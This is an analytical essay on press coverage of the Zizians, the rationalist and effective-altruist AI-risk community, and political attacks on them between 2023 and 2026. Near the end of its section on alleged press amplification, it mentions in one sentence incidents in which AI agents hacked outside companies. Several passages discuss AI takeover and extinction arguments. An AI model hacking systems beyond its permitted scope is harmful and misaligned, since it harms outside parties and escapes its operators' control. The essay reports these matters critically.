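Frightened acquaintances had seen the group firsthand, but they also had reasons to distance themselves from LaSota as much as possible, and Salamon had been a target of the protest. Some claims reached the press indirectly. Read described LaSota's escape from the scene in Vallejo by quoting an anonymous write-up, which quoted someone who had spoken to the police. Court filings set out what one side hopes to prove. They show whom the authorities suspect, but none of these sources could establish who planned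 the killings or whether LaSota gave orders.

Reporters filled that gap partly by using the name "Zizians", which means followers of Ziz and so implies that she leads them. In February 2025, the Associated Press's *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence* reported that the members "called themselves" Zizians. A year later, its reporters wrote that outsiders had given them the name, which fits Beam's finding that it began on the warning website. Gwen Danielson, one of LaSota's earliest companions, denied that LaSota was a cult leader. Byron mentioned this denial but dismissed it in the same sentence, arguing that the members "certainly follow her like one".

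Zajko made the longest reply to the press, a 20-page statement from jail that accused journalists of printing speculation as fact. *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, May 2025) quotes her as writing "The papers are lying" and "My friends and I aren't a murder cult". She complained that the coverage made them "Satan's lapdogs, the devil, and the Manson family all rolled into one". She had an obvious interest in saying so, and prosecutors have since charged her with murder. However, she was right that nobody had then shown that the group had murdered six people, and the official account still does not show this. The newspaper itself used the term "extremist group", which is also hostile but at least refers to politics and conduct.

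Press coverage affected the arrests. On 15 February 2025 the Associated Press published its first long account of the "cultlike" group. The next day a Maryland landowner reported strangers in black living in trucks near his home. A police dispatcher mentioned the article to Brandon Jeffries, the state trooper who answered the call. He testified that the coverage, the strangers' ammunition belts and the chains on their tyres had heightened his suspicions. LaSota told him they were willing to leave, but he wanted to identify them first. He wrote in his report that the suspects had "ties with the Zizians Cult", and the Associated Press quoted him a year later.

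## AI doomers as an apocalyptic sect, 2023–2026

Before 2023, reporters mostly treated the fear of AI as one of a subculture's odd beliefs. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed that within months. In 2023 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter urging the industry to pause, and another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google to warn the public. AI risk became national news, and reporters wanted to know who had long been worrying about it, who funded them and which politicians were listening to them.

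Reporters can document a group's influence more reliably than its atmosphere, because grants and government jobs leave records. But they kept the religious vocabulary of the earlier features, and many articles from these years combine a well-documented account of funding with a much looser comparison to a doomsday sect.

### The Washington Post on student groups

In July 2023 the Washington Post described how worries about AI had spread through universities. The Anchorage Daily News also ran the story, as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on bringing talented people into AI safety. A new fellowship paid student leaders as much as $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. In a year and a half, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses.

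Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's group in 2022, drew his plan for it as a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil and the most promising ones as the roots. He wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to guard against "reputational hazards". This gave critics a fair reason to worry, because those professors were the experts most likely to disagree with the group. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, saw a related problem in the forums where members reviewed one another's work. He called them "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

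The evidence for the religious comparison was weaker. The newspaper reported that unnamed critics thought the movement's claims could sound "closer to a religion than research". Timnit Gebru, the first critic it quoted, complained instead that the movement had "hijacked" the conversation. One subheading was "The 'EA Kool-Aid'", an allusion to the poisoned drink at Jonestown. The phrase came from Edwards's teaching partner, Steve Luby, who had said that people don't need to drink it to have genuine concerns about AI. Used alone as a subheading, the phrase suggested that people with such concerns had drunk it.

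The story included replies. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy compared the foundation's work on AI to its work on pandemics, which people had also considered theoretical until the coronavirus arrived. When told that some people found the movement cultish, Mukobi said he understood the concern. Stanford was by then planning a computer science course on the subject, taught by a postdoctoral fellow, which makes the field look less like a closed sect.

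### Politico on funded advisers

In October 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, placed the fellows. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a think tank at Georgetown University and, in 2023 alone, more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government.

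Bordelon cited documents, grant figures and ethics specialists who spoke on the record. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that the new laws would regulate. An Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in the company. Levine replied that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, and Moskovitz promised to put any profits into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. But Bordelon found a 2022 document inviting candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". According to the same document, the programme valued ideological diversity, so it doesn't prove that Horizon turned sceptics away.

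It is harder to tell whether the network served the AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licences for advanced AI, which several people in the network supported, would protect the few firms able to get them. Levine answered that such rules would cost the largest companies most. Bordelon also reported that an Anthropic co-founder opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", which counts against the theory that the fellows were advancing Anthropic's interests.

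The headline claimed much more than the article showed. Thousands of people work for Congress, and several offices told Politico that their members made their own decisions. Outside funding for such jobs was also common. The American Association for the Advancement of Science also paid for fellows, and that December Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were funding key congressional staff.

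Other outlets made the claim even stronger. Four days after Politico's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Some of Bordelon's sources had complained of concealment, but he had found several of the fellows' placements on Horizon's public website. The New American went further with the headline *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, since tentacles are a familiar image from conspiracy theories.

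Politico used the word "cult" in a follow-up that December, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, but attributed it to "some observers". One of them, Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said members could be recognized by their habit of "putting their names in three letters, like SBF", the nickname of Sam Bankman-Fried. Other observers mentioned a group house and polyamory. Politico also wrote in its own voice of "prophets of the AI apocalypse" and their "almost messianic belief".

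In the same article, Connell made the more serious allegation that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to emphasise catastrophic risks so that Open Philanthropy would keep funding the centre. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats "long predated" the first grant. Two other biosecurity researchers would speak only anonymously, because funders linked to effective altruism paid their organisations. If their fear was justified, a single donor had too much power over a small field, whether or not anyone in it belonged to a cult.

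Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, objected to the reporter's phrase "believe this stuff". He asked whether it meant believing "that pandemics can be bad". Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, added that a broad set of experts now recognised the risk from AI.

### Cade Metz and the techno-religion

*The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, by Cade Metz (New York Times, 4 August 2025), made the most sustained religious comparison. Metz built the comparison around Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where rationalists hold conferences, and called the venue a "temple" in his first paragraph.

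The comparison is strong in several respects. Rationalists have a founding text, the Sequences, which people meet at Lighthaven every Tuesday evening to read and discuss, "almost like a Bible study". They have a prophecy that AI will either give humanity a much better life or destroy it, and they believe the people building AI are responsible for which one happens. Each December hundreds of them gather to mark the winter solstice with songs and stories. At the 2024 celebration the master of ceremonies, Ozy Brennan, warned that if humanity failed, "100 percent of the children will die, and so will everyone else". Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told Metz that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that all of it applied here.

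Metz reported that rationalists and effective altruists had put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, laboratories and think tanks. Lighthaven alone cost $16.5 million. According to a legal complaint, that money came from Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. The owners later returned Bankman-Fried's share in a court settlement.

Some members describe themselves in similar terms. Ray Arnold, who created the solstice event in 2011 and works at Lighthaven, calls himself a "village priest", according to Duncan. At the December 2025 event, his voice breaking, Arnold told nearly five hundred people that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". The resemblance to a religion is partly deliberate, because Arnold wanted a ritual for people who had none.

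Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, moved the comparison from religion to cult when he asked how much more "cult-y" the group had to be. His evidence was "the billions at stake and the radical transformation of lives", but those are signs of power and would also describe a central bank. He also said such groups get people to ignore problems "in the here and now" for the sake of "some fantastical future", which is closer to what people usually mean by a cult. But this assumes that the future is fantastical, which is the point in dispute, and it fits poorly with effective altruists who pay for malaria nets. Epstein's own essay, *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, applied the comparison to the technology world generally.

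Metz quoted a theologian, a chaplain and an anthropologist, but he quoted no AI scientist on whether the warnings were correct. He set that question aside with the clause "Whether they are right or wrong in their near-religious concerns about A.I." He also called Roko's basilisk a "Rationalist belief", though most LessWrong readers had rejected the argument.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from Metz's article. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* replaced his term "gated complex" with "compound", a word many Americans associate with Waco. SFist described the article as kind to the rationalists, called it strange that Metz never mentioned the Zizians, and speculated, without offering evidence, about whether someone had called in a favour at the newspaper.

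### What the resemblance can show

A week after the article appeared, the blogger who had questioned Metz about Slate Star Codex interviewed him again. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD (2025) asked why he had used the word "near-religious" in a news story when "their concerns about AI" would have been just as informative. Metz answered that ordinary readers needed to know that nobody could explain how today's technology would come to destroy humanity. He called the belief that it would "a leap of faith".

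ZMD objected that an uncertain argument is not an article of faith, and that a reporter could quote experts who think an argument is wrong, or report that its supporters are fooling themselves, without calling it faith. As an example, ZMD cited the research group METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Metz replied that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop.

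Both of Metz's points were reasonable in August 2025, but they were arguments about evidence, and one cited a productivity study. He was treating the forecast as an empirical claim that might turn out to be false, so "uncertain" would have described it more accurately than "near-religious". The trend has continued since then, and AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

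The general objection is that a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be true. The Manhattan Project physicists' sense of destiny, for example, had no effect on whether the bomb would explode. In Metz's article, the AI researcher Sonia Joseph compared the appeal of AI work to that of the Manhattan Project, which people had also found "mythic".

But the resemblance affects how much weight to give believers' agreement with one another. If five hundred people share a text, a ritual and a set of donors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of five hundred people who reached the same view separately. Hinton's view matters for this reason. ZMD pointed out that Hinton had put the danger above 50 per cent and had plainly not got the idea from Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz, who had broken the story of Hinton's departure from Google, answered that many of Hinton's students disagreed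 with him. Their disagreement is a good reason to quote them, but it doesn't show that Hinton belongs to a sect.

One commenter on the interview did not take "near-religious" as an insult. The commenter noted that many of the newspaper's readers are religious, and suspected that the phrase offended rationalists mainly because they think poorly of religion.

Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reported Émile Torres's view that doomers belong to the same futuristic faith as accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and that the two groups are fighting a "clash of eschatologies". It opened with a man throwing a petrol bomb at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, which encouraged readers to connect the faith with violence before the article explained it.

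That May, Metz interviewed an entrepreneur, Jeremy Nixon, about scientists who had given up traditional religion in favour of technology, in an article extracted in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026). Two days earlier, a tax professor's legal blog had carried part of *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, in which Balwit (2026) wrote that AI researchers joke at parties about "building God" but that no one she has met means it literally. As chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, she has an interest in making the company look sane, but jokes at parties are still poor evidence of religious belief.

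### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. Pretraining is the stage that gives a large model most of its abilities. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Duncan, Coxon left two months before his shares vested, and the post had more than a hundred million views within a day.

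The first news reports were fairly plain. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) put the warning in its headline and attributed it to the researcher. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, for The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) carefully reported that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race but had not called it fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

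Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Stanciuc reported that the company was "not on a path to finding" a plan, which is slightly stronger than what Hubinger wrote.

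Neither report had to use religious vocabulary, because two named employees had described their own work. At first, some people instead suspected that the resignation was a publicity stunt, according to Solnit (2026), who took this in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* as a measure of how little the public trusts the industry. Coxon had expected this suspicion, since he wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt."

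### How the press reported the administration's attacks

The following week the Trump administration attacked the people giving the warnings. On 14 September Donald Trump called fears about AI a hoax and a "sick conspiracy". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and two days later an account linked to the department added that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country", as Mathur reported.

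Three explanatory articles in Axios mostly attributed the attacks to officials. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, analysed Trump's posts as his usual political language applied to a new subject. Basu attributed the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" to Trump's adviser David Sacks, but wrote in his own voice of "the AI safety panic", which passes judgment on the warnings.

In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) explained effective altruism briefly and accurately, including its work on malaria and farm animals. He quoted Trump, the Defense Department and its under secretary Emil Michael, who called the ideology "pretty dystopian". He quoted no effective altruists in reply.

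The attack closest to the cult label appeared in Curi and Caputo (2026), *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. They had obtained a memo circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser who does not work there. They wrote that it sought to paint effective altruism as "a fringe, cultish collective", but that phrase is theirs, and none of the lines they quoted from the memo contains "cult". In those lines, the adviser accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and of having "built the AI-doom pipeline".

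Curi and Caputo included the other side's view, but took it from old interviews. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had said of effective altruism in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." They also quoted an unnamed Democratic donor who called the movement's beliefs "crazy", and disclosed that the donor had invested in an AI company. They noted that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all called for slower development, so the warnings were not confined to one movement.

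Semafor's Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, also reported the portrayal without endorsing it, writing that the administration was "casting" effective altruists "as the enemy". Forlini (2026) and her Fortune co-author Beatrice Nolan explained the politics most fully in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, arguing that officials were using culture-war rhetoric to discredit a wider public anxiety before it led to legislation. They also explained why the movement was an easy target, citing a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of members were left-leaning and 75 per cent were white.

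Even so, the Fortune article has "fringe" in its headline and compares the movement to other "dogmas that purport to have simple, good intentions". It also suggests that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. Its evidence is a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but a single poll can't show a change.

### Outlets that drew a hostile picture themselves

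Some publications described the movement much as the administration did, while others found it just as sinister for opposite reasons. The New York Post was in the first group. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a Post story, based on a report by the Bull Moose Project, which said that "doomers have been spending a fortune". The story put their donations at $611 million, combining money given to political candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations. That total did not show how much had gone to politicians and how much to research. Pixel Envy called the story "deceptive even for them".

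The New Republic attacked effective altruism from the left. The subtitle of Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) said that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified an "antisocial oligarchy". No official supplied that description. It may be true of some rich donors, but it is a claim about their motives, and it is hard to reconcile with a movement that began by asking members to give away a tenth of their income. Gyauch-Lewis also called the Defense Department's post "seemingly unprompted", though it followed a week of news about Coxon and Trump's own posts on the subject.

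In a Tech Policy Press opinion article, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) applied the word "cult" to almost the opposite group, the billionaires who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, above all Musk. She had a good reason to examine their beliefs, since SpaceX had used the promise of such AI to sell shares. But she defined the technology as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent", which few of the people building it would accept. The "cult" label depends mostly on that definition, because anyone who wants a machine like that does sound like a worshipper.

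Within ten days, both the people trying to slow AI down and the people trying to speed it up had been called a cult or something similar. Torres, who repeated the charge against effective altruism that week, has a theory that covers both groups.

### Independent essays and a check of their claims

Several widely shared pieces from these weeks were independent commentary by individuals. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asked readers to imagine the government ignoring aviation experts and paying "oddball drone bloggers" to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones. Greenwood is right that dull, experienced regulators made drones safer. But several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and none is spending billions of dollars to breed such dogs.

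Duncan's "Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse" appeared on 16 September, and Gyges's "AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California" on 23 October. Both argue that a small, strange community has too much influence over AI policy. The table shows the results of checking six of their claims.

| Claim | Essay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger put the risk above one in ten within a decade | Duncan | Correct |
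| A "splinter sect that fled to tugboats" has links to six deaths | Duncan | Misleading: LaSota planned the boats in 2017, before her break with CFAR, and two of the dead were her associates |
| Yudkowsky connected DeepMind's founders with Peter Thiel | Gyges | Correct: Metz reported the same introduction, in 2010 |
| Yudkowsky favoured risking nuclear war to stop AI research anywhere | Gyges | Partly correct: he accepted "some risk of nuclear exchange", but to stop large training runs, not all research |
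| Yudkowsky is advising Senator Bernie Sanders on AI policy | Gyges | Not shown: the post offered as evidence says that Sanders questioned several experts |
| The centre of AI safety is a "sex cult" | Gyges | Not shown: the first evidence is an insult on X |

The insult came from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon and gave no facts to support it. In the same exchange, he called Yudkowsky "a good man" and one of the century's most powerful philosophers. A rationalist writing in Asterisk reported that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building and "shows little interest" in running a cult.

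Gyges has much better evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in advanced AI and with being "critical in the decision to start openai", even though Yudkowsky is trying to stop the technology. This supports the claim that he matters to the industry, but not the claim in the title.

The business site Huxiu published a Chinese translation of Duncan's essay within two days. The translation, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), whose title refers to the rationalist subculture behind Coxon's warning, changed his deadline from the end of the decade to the end of the century. Its summary also stated that the Zizians had caused at least six killings, whereas Duncan's introduction described them only as "linked to six deaths".

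Duncan's best argument in the same summary is that the people who assess AI and the people they assess belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules on conflicts of interest. He wants compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results and outside oversight. These proposals are sensible for any small field with a lot of money, and they don't depend on the religious framing of his section called "The prophet".

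### The charge that the press amplified doom

Other critics think reporters were much too kind. Nirit Weiss-Blatt called 2023 "the year of AI panic" in the headline of a Techdirt article that December. These critics say journalists repeated frightening predictions because such predictions attract readers, and treated a small, well-funded group as scientific authorities.

Part of the case is that when people first tried ChatGPT, they had recently heard about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed the company's chatbot had come to life. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a report that cites Weiss-Blatt's article, makes this point, but it also acknowledges that Lemoine's claim met with scepticism and quotes a New York Times article stating flatly that AI "is not sentient". The Lemoine affair is therefore better evidence that the press covered such claims than that it believed them.

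A second argument is that the people giving the warnings benefit from them. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described a technology elite with "enormous power to shape the conversation". New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed out that Musk and Bankman-Fried had been among the loudest prophets of an AI apocalypse, and that a cynic might think this kept their names in the news. That suspicion is fair for executives, who can warn of their product's terrible power while raising money to build it. It is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, since he gave up shares to make it.

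The coverage of his resignation does show some of the credulity these critics describe. Stanciuc wrote that "everyone involved appears to believe the risk is real", which is a large conclusion to draw from two men, one of whom had left and one of whom had stayed. Maréchal complained more broadly that mainstream discussion treats AI's power to transform the world as "settled fact".

However, the best-known investigations of 2023 quoted many sceptics. The Washington Post printed Edwards's prediction that an AI takeover was "not happening", because people would remain in control for 20 or 30 years. Politico quoted Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Venkatasubramanian called the fears "speculative science fiction". Metz told ZMD that he had repeatedly challenged Hinton in his reporting.

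Some critics complain that the press mocked the doomers, and others that it believed them. Both can be right, because a reporter can give a forecast a lot of space while making the forecasters look like cranks. A count like Cole's, recording whom each article quoted and whether anyone examined the argument, would test both complaints. The poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI might destroy humanity can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show what caused their concern. Weiss-Blatt's side can say that years of alarming headlines frightened them. The other side can point to the incidents that summer in which AI agents hacked outside companies, which would have worried people however reporters described the rationalists.

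## Sympathetic and ambivalent profiles

A few writers listened to the warnings about AI at length but remained unsure. They usually spent more time with rationalists than reporters making a first visit did. They presented the arguments alongside the objections and quoted members who doubted themselves or their friends. But they tended to use the same odd details as other journalists.

Some subjects were happy to share their profiles. Bostrom's website includes the chapter about him from Ough's 2025 book. The Center for AI Safety's press page lists Marantz (2024), *Among the AI Doomsayers*, a New Yorker article about the community in Berkeley. This approval doesn't make either profile accurate, and a critic could take it as a sign that the writer was too kind.

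### Tom Chivers and the doomsday cult question

Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, published *The AI Does Not Hate You* in 2019, which was retitled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* in a later edition. In 2014 he had reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the Telegraph, and several rationalists who thought he had understood it wrote to him. His access was still limited. Scott Alexander was stand-offish, and Yudkowsky apparently agreed only to answer technical questions over Skype. Chivers relied on Paul Crowley, a rationalist who didn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age. Crowley took him to meetings.

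In *Book Review*, Aaronson lists the questions Chivers set out to answer, including whether the rationalists were "just an unusually nerdy doomsday cult" and whether they might be right about AI. By asking both, Chivers avoided judging the community's views on AI by its strangeness.

He concluded that AI was not certain to destroy humanity, but that the danger was too likely to ignore. He saw a "small but non-negligible probability" that people would one day credit Yudkowsky and Bostrom with saving the world. But he later told an interviewer that he gave his money to charities working on malaria and parasitic worms, because it would make more difference there. He also wondered whether work on AI risk was a case of Pascal's mugging. One reader objected that the term applies to odds of less than about one in a trillion, not to a "non-negligible" probability.

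Aaronson praised Chivers for judging ideas "on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". He expected critics to call Chivers a closet rationalist, and replied that Chivers had constantly challenged the people he met. But Aaronson was not a neutral judge, since Chivers describes him in the book as a member of the community and takes his side in an online row about feminism.

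A LessWrong member's *Book review* is more useful for judging Chivers's accuracy. The reviewer, mostly an insider since 2012, often thought "that's close, but not quite right". Chivers called rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians", but most of their leading figures judge actions by their consequences without committing to utilitarianism. He also hinted only vaguely at why other AIs could not stop a dangerous one. That gap matters more, because the step is controversial and readers need it to judge the argument. The reviewer also guessed that a book about rationalists "can't resist mentioning polyamory".

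Chivers also wrote about the misogynists and white nationalists on rationalist forums, two years before the New York Times did. He explained that they gathered there because people debated them politely instead of banning them. This doesn't excuse the forums, but readers learn more from it than from a list of who read whom.

### William MacAskill and the collapse of FTX

In August 2022, while William MacAskill was promoting a book on longtermism, two long magazine articles introduced effective altruism to a wide audience. Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who had written the New Yorker's 2020 article on Slate Star Codex, profiled MacAskill for the magazine under the headline "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism". Lewis-Kraus referred in his first sentence to MacAskill's "personal transfiguration" as a student, and reported that he lived on about £26,000 a year and gave away the rest. In the subtitle,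 the magazine asked whether followers who had turned from global poverty to runaway AI had seen the threats clearly or lost their way.

TIME's cover story that month was Naina Bajekal's article on effective altruism, headlined "Want to Do More Good? This Movement Might Have the Answer".

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and police in the Bahamas arrested Sam Bankman-Fried a month later. On 1 December Lewis-Kraus returned to the subject with an essay on "the question of complicity". TIME's description changed more sharply, and by February 2023 the magazine compared the movement to a secular religion in its investigation of sexual misconduct. In March it reported that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried at his trading firm, Alameda Research, had warned the movement's leaders about him from 2018 onwards, though none of them claimed to have foreseen a fraud on the scale of FTX's.

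| What TIME reported after the collapse | How new it was |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of defrauding customers | New to almost everyone |
| Former colleagues had warned the movement's leaders about him | New to the public, but some leaders had known for years |
| Women accused men in the movement of harassment and assault | New to most readers, though some complaints were years old |
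| Members shared houses, employers and partners, and some feared AI | Old: a reporter could have written it in August 2022 |

The first three facts were good reasons to trust the leaders less. But the comparison with a religion depends mostly on the last fact, which had not changed. The collapse was also not evidence about whether malaria nets save lives or whether AI is dangerous.

Other writers now introduced effective altruism through Bankman-Fried, its most notorious donor. In October 2023 Schneier on Security called the philosophy "radical" and named him when mentioning its popularity with "the cryptocurrency crowd". The essay warned that a "dogmatic" longtermist would willingly sacrifice people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. This extremist was imagined, and philosophers had been raising the same objection before FTX became known.

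Many members of the effective altruism movement stopped using its name. Marantz met people who had lived in the movement's group houses and attended its conferences but would not call themselves effective altruists, including one who was wearing an effective altruism T-shirt.

### Andrew Marantz at Katja Grace's dinner parties

Marantz's article centres on Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, an offshoot of MIRI. Over dinner at her apartment, Crowley summed up the case for worry in two steps, saying that people are building machines that might become vastly smarter than humans, and "that seems pretty dangerous". Josh Rosenberg, who runs a forecasting institute, asked whether intelligence itself was dangerous. Grace pointed out that mice survive alongside elephants. Another guest, Michael Nielsen, added that rabbits are more intelligent than myxomatosis, a disease that kills them.

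The guests therefore doubted the weakest point of the argument, which a reader would not expect from members of a sect. Crowley put the chance of catastrophe well above 80 per cent. Grace said she was deeply confused and could only place it between 10 and 90 per cent.

Marantz includes many odd details. At one house, a guest with sparkly toenails unfolds a lawn chair in the living room, closes his eyes and later leaves without a word. At another, people sing a "nerd-folk anthem" about supply lines and then cuddle "in various permutations", and Marantz loses track of whose children are whose.

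But Marantz also used private lives to explain who had power over whom. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. The foundation's head was then engaged to an OpenAI employee, Daniela Amodei, and shared a house with Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI for several years. An employee of an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded told Marantz about once asking what its conflict-of-interest policy was, and said "they just laughed". Readers need to know about these living arrangements, unlike the cuddling, because they concern the control of money.

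The only person who uses the word "cult" in Marantz's article is an opponent, the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen, who had accused "the AI risk cult" of a moral panic. Marantz wrote that the scene "may or may not be a delusional bubble", and that everyone would find out in a few years.

Covarrubias (2024), in *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, called Marantz's article "surprisingly good" and "honest, balanced, and even funny". Crowley was less satisfied. According to Covarrubias, most of Crowley's concerns were about the article's focus on the people instead of their ideas. The dinner scene supports this criticism, since Marantz reported the objection about rabbits but no answer to it, and the guests were soon admiring Snoop Dogg's remarks on AI. Elsewhere, though, he explained how a machine could do great harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal.

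### The New York Times on Yudkowsky

In September 2025, six weeks after Cade Metz's article on the "techno-religion", the New York Times published a very different piece, a profile of Yudkowsky by Metz's colleague Kevin Roose. DT Next reprinted it as *DoomsdAI*. Yudkowsky refused at first because he thinks rational people should care about ideas and not personalities. He later agreed, partly in the hope of winning people over, and Roose met him several times.

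Roose put objections to Yudkowsky and printed the answers. When Roose raised researchers' progress in understanding how AI models work, Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. He accepted that a shutdown would delay new medicines, but did not think they were worth "exterminating all life on Earth". Asked whether followers might turn violent, he said humanity was more likely to die from doing too little than too much. Unlike Grace, he expressed no doubt about the main point, so the doubt had to come from Roose.

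The headline called Yudkowsky "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom", and Roose described him as a "doomsday preacher" whose beard had once been of "rabbinical length". Roose also mentioned the golden top hat that Yudkowsky had given up for his book tour and the erotic novel he had withdrawn from sale. In the DT Next text, the word "cult" appears only in "cult hit", which describes the Harry Potter story.

Roose was not persuaded. He saw essentially no chance of an international treaty to stop AI, and put his own estimate of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, which he said made him "a tame moderate". That range includes the median of 9 per cent given in one survey by AI researchers who had thought a lot about the danger, so a "moderate" here still sees a considerable risk of disaster. The profile opens with Yudkowsky telling Roose there is a 99.5 per cent chance that AI will kill him, though near the end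 Yudkowsky says "Stop making up these numbers" when complaining about people trading such probabilities.

*More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, found a more precise weakness in Yudkowsky's case. The reviewer, who disclosed that she too worried about superintelligent AI, wrote that the "intelligence explosion", a sudden leap in a machine's abilities, was probably the most controversial premise among people who share that worry. Roose explained the idea but did not mention the dispute. Someone inside a community is more likely to know which of its arguments other members reject.

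### Harper's in 2026, and two writers who knew the blogs

Harper's published Sam Kriss's "Child's Play" in March 2026, eleven years after it ran Sam Frank's feature. The article is partly about the start-up founder Roy Lee and also describes a dinner with Alexander. In a passage quoted in Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026), Kriss wrote that rationalism is, "depending on whom you ask", a major intellectual movement, a nerdy subculture or "a small network of friend groups and polycules".

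That is a fair account of the disagreement, but Kriss's history is less reliable. He wrote that rationalists took up Bayes's theorem, the formula behind Bayesian reasoning, and then "discovered" in the mid-2000s that AI might kill everyone. The blogger at Delight Springs questioned the word "discovered", repeating it in brackets. Kriss also had the order wrong, since Yudkowsky was working on AI risk before he wrote the essays that brought the community together. Kriss called AI the rationalists' "overriding concern ever since", but respondents to LessWrong's 2013 survey ranked it third among catastrophes, and Marantz dated its dominance to around 2015.

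Kriss wrote that rationalists want to abandon all existing ways of gaining knowledge and start from scratch. *Rat Traps*, a 2024 essay by Sheon Han for Asterisk, gives a more accurate picture. Han had read rationalist blogs since 2015 but had never gone to a meet-up. He remembered people who pored over academic preprints, and he thought the best of them were good at passing on other people's knowledge.

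Han had since grown bored. He found the blogs full of stock phrases and Yudkowsky's latest posts long-winded, condescending and short of evidence. He thought the community rewarded members for acting weird and everyone wanted Alexander's approval. He concluded that the community was becoming "something more anodyne and decidedly less edgy than a cult: a fandom". The word fits what he had seen, since a fandom has revered texts and favourite authors but doesn't control its members. But Han knew the community only as a reader, so he could not say what happened in its houses and offices.

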